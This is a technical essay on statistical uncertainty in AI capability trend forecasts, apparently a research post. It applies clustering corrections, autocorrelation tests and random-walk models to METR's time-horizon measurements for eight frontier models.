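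Even a weak correlation can matter if clusters are large. Cameron and Miller describe Moulton's regression of the earnings of 18,946 American workers on characteristics of their states. The regression errors for two workers in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. But there were 387 workers per state on average, and workers in the same state shared the same value of the explanatory variable, so ρ_x was 1. The factor was 13.3, and the correct standard errors were 3.7 times as large as the usual ones.

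### Three patterns of release dates

Suppose that ρ_e is 0.45 and that models come in clusters of three, with each cluster released on a single day. This is roughly what happens when a developer launches several versions of one base model together. Models in a cluster share a release date, so ρ_x = 1 and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.9, the same as Kish's design effect for an average. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.9, so intervals should be about 1.38 times as wide.

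The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of an evaluator who tests two nearly identical versions of every model. With m = 2 and both correlations close to 1, the factor is almost 2. It cancels the doubling of Sxx, so the standard error is about the same as with one version of each model.

If the clusters are developers whose releases are spread over the whole period, so that a model's developer doesn't help predict its release date, then ρ_x = 0 and the factor is 1. The usual interval for the slope then needs no adjustment, however strongly each developer's errors are correlated, because pairs of a developer's models on the same side of the average date and pairs on opposite sides make contributions to the slope's variance that cancel out.

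The factor can also be less than 1. Suppose three developers each release four models, all on the same four dates. Each developer's deviations from the average date add up to zero, so ρ_x = −1/3 and the factor is 1 + 3 × (−1/3) × 0.45 = 0.55. If a developer's models are always half a doubling above the trend, its early and late models are raised equally, which doesn't change the slope. Only the other 55% of the error variance affects the slope estimate, so the interval that assumes independence is too wide. Similarly, Kalton and colleagues show that a survey sample drawn from every region in proportion to its population has a design effect of at most 1, because differences between regions no longer add to the error.

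These factors compare the true variance of the slope with σ²/Sxx, but an analyst doesn't know σ² and has to use s², calculated from the scatter around the fitted line. The line absorbs part of any shared error, which leaves too little scatter. If D₁ is the variance inflation for the mean and D₂ is that for the slope, the expected value of s² is

σ² × (n − D₁ − D₂) / (n − 2)

For twelve models in four same-day clusters of three, both inflations are 1.9 and s² is on average 18% too small, so the interval should be 1.5 times as wide, rather than 1.38 times. With dozens of clusters, this extra correction is negligible.

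### One dataset, several effective sample sizes

An analyst can group the eight models from METR's suite by developer or by whether they came before or after the arrival of reasoning models. Both groupings have clusters of five and three, so they give the same design effect for the mean, but their factors for the slope are very different. The table assumes a correlation of 0.45 between the errors of models in the same group. It also includes the case where all eight models share an error.

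| Models that share an error | Inflation, mean | n_eff, mean | Inflation, slope | n_eff, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Those from the same developer | 2.46 | 3.2 | 1.08 | 7.4 |
| Those from the same period | 2.46 | 3.2 | 1.96 | 4.1 |
| All eight | 4.15 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 14.5 |

Grouping the models by developer barely changes the variance of the slope. OpenAI's five models span almost the whole period, so an error they share raises GPT-4 as well as GPT-5, and on balance their pairs reduce the variance. Anthropic's three models all date from 2025, so their pairs increase it. The two effects nearly cancel, and ρ_x is only 0.05. Grouping by period puts each cluster entirely on one side of the average date, which raises ρ_x to 0.66 and almost doubles the variance.

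The effective number of independent models in a dataset therefore depends on the quantity being estimated. If all eight models share an error, they count as 1.9 independent models for estimating the level of the frontier and 14.5 for estimating its growth rate. The second figure exceeds eight because the common part of the error drops out of the slope, leaving less noise than in eight independent models with the same total variance. Kalton and colleagues make the same point about surveys, where different estimates from the same survey, such as a mean and a regression coefficient, have different design effects. They also warn against applying one survey's design effect to another. Similarly, a factor calculated for METR's models would not automatically apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the models, dates and errors are different.

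### An error common to every model

The last row of the table deserves a closer look, because shared tasks are the most obvious link between all the models in a trend. Suppose a feature of the task suite adds the same amount c to the logarithm of every model's horizon. Each y becomes y + c, and the average becomes ȳ + c. The slope is then

Σ(x − x̄)[(y + c) − (ȳ + c)] / Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx = b

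An error c shared by every model moves the whole line up by c and leaves its slope b unchanged. If the human completion times behind the eight horizons were all too long by a factor of 2.3, the horizons would be too long by 1.2 doublings, but the growth rate would still be 2.79 doublings a year. The predicted date of a milestone would move by c/b.

The usual standard error and confidence interval for the slope need no adjustment for an error common to all n models. In Moulton's terms, the models form one cluster, so ρ_x is −1/(n − 1) and the slope's variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ_e. The scatter around the line also excludes the common error, so s² estimates σ²(1 − ρ_e) and already includes this factor.

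This protection disappears when the error affects only some of the models. Suppose the tasks overstate the horizons of the five 2025 models by half a doubling each but measure the three older models correctly. The estimated slope is then 0.25 doublings a year too high. Correcting it would lower the slope from 2.79 to 2.54 and lengthen the doubling time from 131 to 144 days.

An error that grows steadily with release date is even harder to deal with. If the tasks exaggerated progress by an additional 0.2 doublings every year, the slope would be 0.2 too high but the residuals would not change, so no clustering adjustment could reveal the error. Only better measurements of the long tasks or a second measure of capability could reveal it.

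### Which links matter for a growth rate

The sources of dependence among frontier models therefore differ greatly in their effect on the slope. Advances that reach many companies at about the same time, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, are probably the most important. They create large clusters of models with similar dates, and Moulton's factor grows with the size of the clusters and the closeness of their dates. Models that share a base also have a ρ_x close to 1, because they are usually released within months of each other, but their clusters are small.

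Distillation has a similar effect when the student follows its teacher quickly. In a trend spanning several years, a teacher and student six months apart are usually on the same side of the average date, so any error the student inherits adds to the variance of the slope.

A developer's lasting advantage or weakness has little effect on the estimated growth rate if it has released models throughout the period. The effect is larger for a developer that joined late, because all its models are at one end of the trend line. The common concern that a few companies dominate the data therefore applies more to the level of the frontier than to its growth rate.

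Competition can even reduce the variance of the slope. When one company adopts a new method a year before another, their errors that year are negatively correlated, and the errors partly cancel because the companies' models came out at around the same time.

The analysis so far assumes that correlation within a cluster is constant, but it probably fades as releases get further apart, which is a form of serial correlation. Cameron and Miller note that when correlation fades in this way, clustering inflates the variance by less than when errors are equally correlated.

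### When to adjust for clustering

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the need to adjust depends on two facts about the origin of the data: whether the sample contains only some of the clusters in the population of interest, and whether members of a cluster tend to receive the same value of the explanatory variable, as when a whole state adopts a policy. Analysts usually adjust when they suspect that errors within a cluster are correlated, but the paper argues that this is the wrong test.

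In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 clusters. Treatment was assigned at random to individual units. It raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. The researchers repeatedly drew a random 1% of the units and estimated the average effect. Confidence intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value the intended 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it almost every time.

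The wide intervals would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected from a population of 1,000. The estimate would then also have depended on which clusters were chosen, and the narrow intervals would have been wrong. An analyst can't tell the two situations apart from the sample, so comparing the two standard errors and choosing the larger doesn't settle which is correct.

Real data can fall between these extremes. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings from a census sample that covered every US state. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their method, which accounts for the presence of every state in the sample, gave 0.0035.

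For capability trends, the answer depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the past or forecast the future. An analyst who only wants to know how fast a particular set of models improved already has all the relevant base models in the data, and an unusually strong one is part of the history being described. A forecaster wants to know how fast the industry will continue to improve, and future models will come from base models and training methods that don't exist yet. The base models and methods seen so far are a small part of that larger population, so adjusting for them makes sense. The second test also supports adjusting, because models built on the same base model have similar release dates.

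The case for clustering by developer is weaker. The companies at the frontier today will probably build many of the next frontier models, so they are closer to the full population than to a small sample of it. An analyst could give each developer its own level and estimate a common slope, which would remove any constant advantage a developer has. It would not remove changes in a developer's relative performance over time, such as the slow pretraining progress and later catch-up that gw suspects at OpenAI.

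Applying this framework to AI models requires some caution. Abadie and colleagues developed it for treatment effects, and the 2017 version explicitly leaves the complications of data collected over time to later work. Model release dates also aren't random, since a developer may delay a launch because a model is weak. But it still matters whether repeating the process would produce new clusters or the same ones again.

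### A wider interval for the eight-model slope

Grouping the eight models by period gave a factor of 1.96, or about 2, which I use here to illustrate moderate dependence. It raises the standard error from 0.35 to 0.50 and widens the 95% interval from 1.9–3.7 doublings a year to 1.6–4.0. The central estimate of the doubling time stays at 131 days, but its interval widens from 100–190 days to about 90–230 days, mostly at the slow end.

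The inflation of 2 is illustrative, and the true figure could be lower or higher. If the errors were correlated by period as strongly as the table assumes, the scatter around the line would also understate the errors' spread. Correcting for both effects would multiply the variance by about 3.3 and give an interval of 1.2 to 4.3 doublings a year.

The multiplier of 2.45 standard errors is also questionable because it assumes eight independent points. Replacing the eight with an n_eff of about four would leave two degrees of freedom and raise the multiplier to 4.3, but Kaur cautions that an effective sample size is an approximation for variances and can't simply be inserted into formulas that expect a count of independent observations. Cameron and Miller warn that clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, which can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 depending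 on the data. Grouping the eight models by period or by developer gives only two clusters.

Two periods are too few to estimate ρ_e, the correlation between errors within a period. The five recent models might score high because they share a favourable error or because the underlying trend is steep, and a straight line would fit the data about equally well in either case. The value of ρ_e therefore has to come from a larger dataset or from a judgement about how the models were developed.

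## Residuals that persist from one release to the next

Kish's formula gives every pair of models in a cluster the same correlation, however far apart their release dates. For errors that fade, statisticians usually start from the first-order autoregressive model, in which each error is a fraction of the previous one plus something new:

e_t = φe_(t−1) + u_t

Here t numbers the releases in order, φ is a constant between −1 and 1, and u_t is a shock independent of everything before it. If φ is 0.5 and a model is one doubling above the trend, the best guess is that the next release will be half a doubling above the trend and the one after that a quarter. Errors k releases apart have correlation φ^k.

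A series of n releases contains n − k pairs that are k apart, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)φ^k], with k running from 1 to n − 1

In a long, evenly spaced series, φ^k shrinks to almost nothing before k/n becomes noticeable, so the bracket approaches

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The variance inflation factor is 3 when φ = 0.5, so twelve observations carry about as much information as four independent ones. It is 9 when φ = 0.8. The same factor applies to the slope of a long series, because neighbouring releases have similar dates and therefore similar weights in the slope estimate.

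The inflation factor of 3 applies to a long series. With twelve points and φ = 0.5, the variance is inflated by a factor of 2.7 for the average and 2.1 for the slope. Because the fitted line also absorbs part of the error, the usual formula understates the slope's variance by more than that, a factor of 2.8. The long-series value therefore overstates how much information is lost, but it is a good guide to how much to correct the usual variance.

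*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) applied the formula to measurements of successive turns in 202 conversations between people and language models. In a worked example, a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turns looks statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.034. If φ is 0.8, the 200 turns are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the p-value rises to 0.51. In the real data, 81 associations were significant under the usual test, and 34 of them were no longer significant after correction.

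### Laws that never existed

The classic demonstration of the harm, from economics, is *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004). In it, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan examined a common method of measuring a law's effect, which compares the change in states that passed the law with the change in states that didn't. Of the 65 published papers they found that used the method on data that could be serially correlated, only five corrected for this correlation.

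In "How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?", Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used invented laws to measure how much persistent residuals matter. They averaged the wages of American women from 1979 to 1999 by state and year, which gave 21 observations for each of 50 states. For each law, they drew a starting year at random between 1985 and 1995 and picked 25 states at random to be "affected". They then estimated the law's effect in the usual way, and repeated the exercise hundreds of times. Since the laws had no effect, a test at the 5% level should have found an effect about 5% of the time, but it found one about 44% of the time.

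Wages that are unusually high in one year tend to stay high. After removing state and year averages, Bertrand and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.51 between wages in successive years. They also simulated data with known values of this correlation, φ. The false-positive rate was 5% when φ was 0, and it rose to 12%, 19%, 33% and 37% when φ was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Persistent errors inflate the false-positive rate only when the explanatory variable is persistent too. When the researchers replaced the permanent laws with ones that switched on and off at ten random dates, the false-positive rate fell to 5%, although wages were just as persistent as before. Capability trends are among the worst cases because their explanatory variable, release date, only ever increases, so a run of good models late in the series looks like a steeper slope.

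The false-positive rate was lower for shorter series, at 15% with seven years of wage data and 8% with five. Reducing the number of states from 50 to 6 made much less difference, leaving the rate at 38%.

### Releases a few weeks apart

The autoregressive model counts releases and ignores the calendar. It gives o3 and Claude Opus 4, released 36 days apart, the same correlation as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 287 days apart. A better assumption for irregular dates is that correlation decays with elapsed time:

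Corr(eᵢ, eⱼ) = exp(−Δt/L)

Δt is the time between the two releases and L is the time in which the correlation falls to 37%. For evenly spaced releases, this is the autoregressive model with φ = exp(−Δt/L). The eight models are 141 days apart on average, so φ = 0.5 corresponds to an L of about 200 days.

If L is six months, the errors of o3 and Claude Opus 4 have a correlation of 0.82, and the two together count as 2/(1 + 0.82), or 1.1, independent models for estimating the level of the frontier. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have a correlation of only 0.21 and count as 1.7 independent models.

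More frequent releases therefore eventually stop helping, and a forecaster needs a longer record to learn much more. The eight models span 2.7 years and, with L at six months, provide as much information about the average level as 2.9 independent models would. A hundred models spread evenly over the same period would be equivalent to about 3.3.

The table below gives results for the eight models with three values of L. The last column is the factor by which the usual 95% interval for the slope should be widened, including the correction for too little scatter.

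| L | Correlation, o3 and Claude Opus 4 | n_eff, level | n_eff, slope | Widening of slope interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.67 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 0.82 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 0.91 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

With L at six months, the interval for the slope widens from 1.9–3.7 doublings a year to about 1.3–4.3, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 86 to 275 days. Lengthening L to a year hardly reduces the effective sample size for the slope, because errors that last that long raise early and late models together. The interval still has to widen, because the fitted line absorbs more of the error and the scatter around it becomes a worse guide to the error's true size.

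### What eight residuals can reveal

A plot of the residuals against release date is the usual check for persistence, because persistent errors produce long runs of residuals with the same sign. In order of release, the residuals of the eight models are +1.20, −0.57, −1.54, −0.14, +0.48, −0.06, +0.44 and +0.19. They form five runs, which is also the average for four positive and four negative numbers in random order, so the signs show no evidence of persistence.

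The lag-1 autocorrelation uses the residuals' sizes as well as their signs. It is the sum of the products of each residual and the one before, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. For the eight models it is 0.08.

The Durbin–Watson statistic is a closely related measure:

d = Σ(e_t − e_(t−1))² / Σe_t²

If successive residuals are similar, their differences are small and d is low. In a long series d is about 2(1 − φ), so it is near 2 for independent errors and near 0 for very persistent ones. The test needs only the residuals, in time order, from a regression with an intercept. Its exact threshold depends on the explanatory variable, so the published tables give two bounds. For eight points and one explanatory variable, the test rejects independence at the 5% level if d is below 0.76, does not reject it if d is above 1.33, and is inconclusive in between. For twenty points the bounds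 are 1.20 and 1.41. The eight models have a d of 1.52, so the test does not reject independence.

The test had little chance of detecting autocorrelation. Least squares makes the residuals add up to zero and removes any slope from them, which forces some positive residuals to have negative neighbours. With these eight release dates, independent errors would give an average autocorrelation of about −0.24 and an average d of 2.3. If φ were 0.5, the average autocorrelation would be about zero and the average d about 1.75, still well above the threshold. The measured values of 0.08 and 1.52 are closer to the averages for φ = 0.5 than to those for independent errors, but eight points are too few to show which is correct.

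More data reduce this downward bias only slowly. In simulations with 50 series of 21 years each and a true φ of 0.8, Bertrand and colleagues still estimated φ at 0.62 on average.

Measurement noise also hides persistence. In another of their simulations, the error combined a very persistent part (φ = 0.95) with pure noise that made up 13% of the variance, and the estimated autocorrelation was only 0.30. METR's time horizon estimates are noisy too. Its interval for o3 is 74 to 201 minutes, or about 0.7 doublings either side of the estimate, although all models tested on the same tasks share some of that error.

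The eight residuals also differ greatly in size. The three oldest models account for 90% of the sum of squares, and nearly all of the positive autocorrelation comes from one pair, GPT-4 1106 and GPT-4o, released half a year apart. Persistence should be strongest among the five models of 2025, which have the shortest gaps between releases, but the products of their successive residuals add up to slightly less than zero. These residuals are all smaller than half a doubling, though, so noise could easily have flipped their signs.

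### Correcting the standard error

Newey–West standard errors, which Schessl describes as routine in empirical economics, keep the fitted line and change only its standard error. They don't require a formula for how the errors fade. With z_t = (x_t − x̄)e_t, the variance of the slope is

[Σz_t² + 2 Σ w_k Σ z_t z_(t−k)] / Sxx², where w_k = 1 − k/(K + 1)

The analyst chooses K, the largest gap, in releases, at which errors may be correlated. The weights w_k give less influence to pairs of errors that are further apart. The method requires a series that is long compared with K.

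For the eight models, this correction for dependence makes matters worse by narrowing the interval. The formula gives a standard error of 0.36 when it ignores all correlation between releases (K = 0), 0.33 when it allows for one lag, and 0.29 when it allows for two. This happens because least squares makes the z_t add up to exactly zero. The products of different z_t must therefore be negative in total, and the formula treats them as negative correlation. A common small-sample adjustment multiplies these variances by 8/6, which raises all the standard errors, but they still fall as lags are added. With twenty points and K of one or two, the problem is less severe, but the estimate still tends to be too low when errors are persistent.

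Generalised least squares also changes the fitted line. It weights observations by their correlations, so several models released close together count for less than the same number spread out. For autoregressive errors, this means subtracting φ times the previous observation's horizon and date from each observation's own, then fitting a line to the results. When release dates are irregular, each subtraction uses exp(−Δt/L) for that gap in place of φ. If the assumed correlations are right, no other unbiased method of weighting the horizons gives a more precise slope.

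With L at six months, the slope for the eight models falls from 2.79 to 2.58 doublings a year, a doubling time of 142 days. It falls because the original GPT-4, which stands alone at the start of the series and well above the ordinary line, has more influence relative to the closely spaced models of 2025. The standard error is 0.50, and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 3.8 doublings a year. The central estimate of when the trend reaches a 167-hour horizon moves from October 2027 to about January 2028.

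All of this depends on L, and estimating L from the same few residuals biases it downward again, which reduces the protection against false positives. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated φ in the wage data and corrected for it, the false-positive rate only fell from 49% to 24%. In simulated data with a true φ of 0.8, the same correction left a rate of about 20%, while using the true value lowered it to 6%.

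Knowing φ does not help if errors do not decay as the autoregressive model assumes. In the wage data, the correlations were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.33 at lags of one, two and three years, a much slower decline than that model allows. Imposing φ = 0.8 on these data still produced false positives 18% of the time. In the simulation that mixed a persistent error with noise, the standard correction had a false-positive rate of 38%.

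For a trend with 8 to 20 models, computing the interval under several plausible values of L, as in the table, is safer than relying on a single estimate of L. Resampling blocks of models avoids a formula for φ but needs many blocks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

The line can also be checked against new releases, which were not used to fit it. Extended to early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the line gives a horizon of 6.9 hours. METR's March 2026 note reports 11 hours 59 minutes for the model, about 0.8 doublings higher. Claude Opus 4.6 is the third release in a row above the line, after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

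A gap of 0.8 doublings is unremarkable, because even with independent errors, the standard error for a single new model at that date is about 1.0 doublings, including uncertainty in the fitted line. Refitting with Opus 4.6 as a ninth model shortens the estimated doubling time from 131 to 126 days and leaves d at about 1.5.

The measurement itself could also account for the whole gap. The 95% interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6 runs from below the line to more than three doublings above it. On private tasks alone, METR's horizon is about 7 hours rather than 12, which is almost exactly on the line. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

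The eight horizons date from before METR's March correction, and this difference in scale has the opposite effect. If the correction lowered the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the maximum of 20%, the extended line would give 6 hours in February 2026, and Opus 4.6 would be a full doubling above it.

Residuals for later models are scarce. In May 2026, METR's running list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, though METR warns readers not to treat the list as complete. The extended trend line passes 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on that suite, in July 2026. After that, the suite can't give a reliable residual even for a model exactly on the trend.

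On 20 November 2026, the date of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, the old line is at 32 hours. If the 40-hour working week that Faisal reports for recent models is roughly their 50% horizon, the frontier is a third of a doubling above the line, and the gap is somewhat larger for models released earlier in the autumn. The frontier is therefore still above the line, as it was in February, but the gap has not clearly grown, although the task suites differ.

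### A persistent shock or the wrong curve

A run of residuals with the same sign has two possible causes. The true trend may be a straight line, with some influence, such as an unusually good training method, raising several releases in a row above it. Or the true trend may be curved, in which case a straight line fitted to it will leave long stretches of points on one side. The Durbin–Watson statistic falls in both cases, so a low value doesn't show which cause is responsible.

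The residuals of the eight models follow the pattern expected if the trend curves upwards. The first is high, the next three are low, and three of the last four are high. Adding a squared term for release date reduces the sum of squared residuals by 57%. The estimated curvature is 2.6 standard errors from zero, just over the threshold of significance for eight points, although the tests for autocorrelation found nothing. The curvature result depends heavily on GPT-4o's low score, and it is reliable only if the remaining errors are independent.

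Doubling times for different periods also suggest that growth has sped up. In the post that introduced the current suite, METR reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. However, METR notes that for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, in which doubling times would shorten.

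Some of the bend might have come from how METR converts passes and fails into horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's success curve has no such flat stretch, and it is a poor fit for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Three of the eight models are in that range. Neighbouring models share this misfit, so it can look like a persistent shock even if the models have no ancestry or training methods in common.

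But it probably doesn't explain the bend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability, a score that doesn't depend on converting task difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling to match METR's horizons, the scores almost coincided with them, so the trend in ability has much the same shape as the trend in METR's published figures.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If Opus 4.6 was 0.8 doublings above a correct line because of a shock with an L of six months, the expected excess falls to 0.3 doublings after six months, 0.1 after a year, and almost zero by October 2027. In that case, the central date for the 167-hour horizon doesn't change, and persistence affects the forecast only by making the slope less certain.

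If the straight line is wrong, its error grows the further ahead it forecasts, and widening the interval around it does not fix this. The curve with the squared term reaches 167 hours in August 2026, fourteen months before the straight line does. For Opus 4.6, the curve predicted 18 hours and the line predicted 7. METR measured 12, with an interval that included both predictions, so the result favored neither.

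For November 2026, the curve gives a horizon of about 600 hours and the line gives 32, while the reported horizon was a working week. That rules out this curve as a forecast, however well it fitted the earlier data. The upward bend across the eight models could also have come from a single jump or a limited period of faster growth when reasoning models arrived, rather than from steady acceleration. Epoch AI found a pattern closer to this in longer records.

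*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the current suite, takes the second view. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in May 2027 with tenfold annual growth, or in January 2029 with threefold growth. Even if growth slows, the lead over the older trend will not decay as an autoregressive error would.

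## Trends in which shocks accumulate

A lead that never decays is the extreme case of persistence, an autoregressive error with φ equal to 1. Some errors in AI trends probably persist this way, because a developer that finds a better training method keeps using it, so the gain carries over to every later model. A lucky test result or a late launch does not carry over to the next release.

The fixed line used so far treats every error as a temporary departure:

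y_t = a + bt + e_t

The alternative is a random walk with drift, a series that moves by a constant average step plus a shock that is never undone:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is again the logarithm of the horizon, μ is the drift, and n_t is the shock in period t. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting value y_0 gives

y_t = y_0 + μt + (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t)

Both equations describe exponential growth with noise, but they give different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose a new model is one doubling better than expected. If this error is temporary and independent of other models' errors, forecasts for later models hardly change. In a random walk, every later forecast rises by one doubling, which brings a milestone forward by five months at 2.4 doublings a year.

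### Two points determine the drift

The natural estimate of the drift is the average step. Over m steps, all the intermediate values cancel:

μ̂ = [(y_1 − y_0) + (y_2 − y_1) + … + (y_m − y_(m−1))] / m = (y_m − y_0) / m

Only the first and last points remain. If each shock has variance K², the variance of the estimate is K²/m.

AI models don't come out at equal intervals, so it makes sense to let the variance of the shocks build up with time, at K² a year. The best estimate of the drift is then the total rise divided by T, the number of years between the first and last release. The variance of this estimate is K²/T, which doesn't depend on the number of models. Halving the standard error takes a record four times as long. The eight models span 2.7 years, so they would need a record of almost eleven years.

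On a fixed line with independent errors, by contrast, more models make the estimate of the slope more precise. With a hundred models spread evenly over the same 2.7 years and the same scatter, the standard error of the slope would fall from 0.35 to about 0.11 doublings a year. In a random walk, the extra 92 models would not make the estimate of the drift any more precise, because each intermediate model reflects all the shocks before it and none after it.

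Intermediate models are still useful for measuring how large the shocks are, and K could not be estimated without them. But gaps in the record do little harm to the estimate of the drift, which would be exactly the same if METR had never tested o3.

### How forecast errors grow

To forecast τ periods ahead, a forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The variance of the error is

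K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, each with variance K², which nobody could predict even with perfect knowledge of the drift. The second term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, and therefore its variance by τ².

The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record extends back. With five past steps and a forecast five steps ahead, each contributes 5K². With the same record and a forecast twenty steps ahead, future shocks contribute 20K² and the error in the drift contributes 80K², so long forecasts from short records are uncertain mainly because the growth rate is uncertain. Future shocks do not accumulate around a fixed line, so if its slope and height were known exactly, a forecast for ten years ahead would be as accurate as one for next month.

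K must also be estimated, which widens intervals further. The errors then follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5.

### The record of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the yearly costs of other technologies. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 53 include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. Most of the series are short, often 15 or 20 years long.

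They tested this by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date and checking them against what happened next. Starting from each possible year in each series, they estimated the drift and K from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K so that errors for technologies as different as beer and transistors were on the same scale and could be pooled.

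The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly in proportion to τ + τ²/m. Their overall size was wrong, however: actual squared errors were about twice what the simple random walk predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock spill over into the following year:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

A shock v now raises the series by v at once and by another θv a year later, for a permanent rise of (1 + θ)v. The series were too short to estimate θ for each technology, so they used a single value for all. The value that best matched the errors, θ = 0.63, implies long-range squared errors 1.9 times as large as those of a simple random walk with the same yearly volatility, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

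With this value, predicted and actual errors agreed very well at horizons from 3 to 20 years. At one and two years the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, though within the range of chance. The distribution of the errors also matched. Forecasts from overlapping periods aren't independent, so Farmer and Lafond judged the match by simulating thousands of artificial datasets. Deviations as large as the real ones occurred in 16% to 21% of the simulations. With θ = 0, the model failed the test decisively.

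Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the same errors it then matched, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. Averaging the values estimated from the individual series gave only 0.25, and the test rejected that value too. But a single number can't easily match the errors at twenty horizons unless the formula has roughly the right shape. Another weakness is that they used the full record to drop the 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved, and a forecaster at the time would not have known which those were.

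Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk to a fixed trend mainly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest observation, while a fixed line may pass well above or below it. They also found it more natural for errors to grow with the horizon even when the parameters are known, as they do in a random walk. Nagy and colleagues, who had earlier fitted fixed trends to similar data, had to make ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons. Formal tests for whether shocks are permanent were of little use on such short series, so the case for the random walk rests on its forecasting performance. Farmer and Lafond leave open whether the model is correctly specified.

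In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested whether they could reduce the errors by linking changes in cost to growth in cumulative production instead of time for 51 of the technologies. Even with the true future production figures, this model forecast only slightly better than time alone. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that its effect is hard to separate from that of time. Replacing release dates with a steadily growing input such as computing power would probably improve an AI trend's forecasts just as little.

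### Few fits to AI data

Very little work published in 2025 and 2026 fits a random walk to AI capability scores. Researchers usually fit a fixed curve instead. Ho and colleagues extend their capability index along a straight line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares several curves for the time horizon, each a fixed function of the release date.

The closest work is theoretical. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model software progress as a series of improvements that arrive at random times, each permanently multiplying capability. More capable AI makes the next improvement arrive sooner, so capability can become infinite at a finite but random date. As that date approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time doesn't shrink as a proportion of that time. If the strength of the feedback is uncertain and may be close to zero,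 the average wait for the date is infinite, even though it is certain to come eventually. The average wait for a milestone is also infinite when the drift may be close to zero. Li and colleagues didn't estimate their model from capability measurements, and they describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

### The eight horizons as a random walk

The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.51 doublings in 2.70 years. The random walk's drift is therefore 2.41 doublings a year, a doubling time of 151 days. This is longer than the fixed line's 131 days because the random walk starts from the original GPT-4, which was 1.2 doublings above that line.

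K comes from the seven changes between successive models. Each change is compared with what the drift predicts for a gap of that length:

| Change | Gap (days) | Actual rise | Expected rise | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 to GPT-4 1106 | 237 | 0.04 | 1.57 | −1.53 |
| GPT-4 1106 to GPT-4o | 189 | 0.47 | 1.25 | −0.77 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 287 | 3.58 | 1.90 | +1.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 0.34 | +0.68 |
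| o3 to Claude Opus 4 | 36 | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5 | 77 | 1.08 | 0.51 | +0.57 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.14 |

Dividing each squared shock by its gap in years, summing the results and dividing by six gives a K² of 2.63, so K is 1.62 doublings. The standard error of the drift is 1.62 / √2.70, or 0.99, almost three times that of the fixed line's slope. The 95% interval runs from about zero, where the horizon doesn't grow, to 4.8 doublings a year, where it doubles every 76 days.

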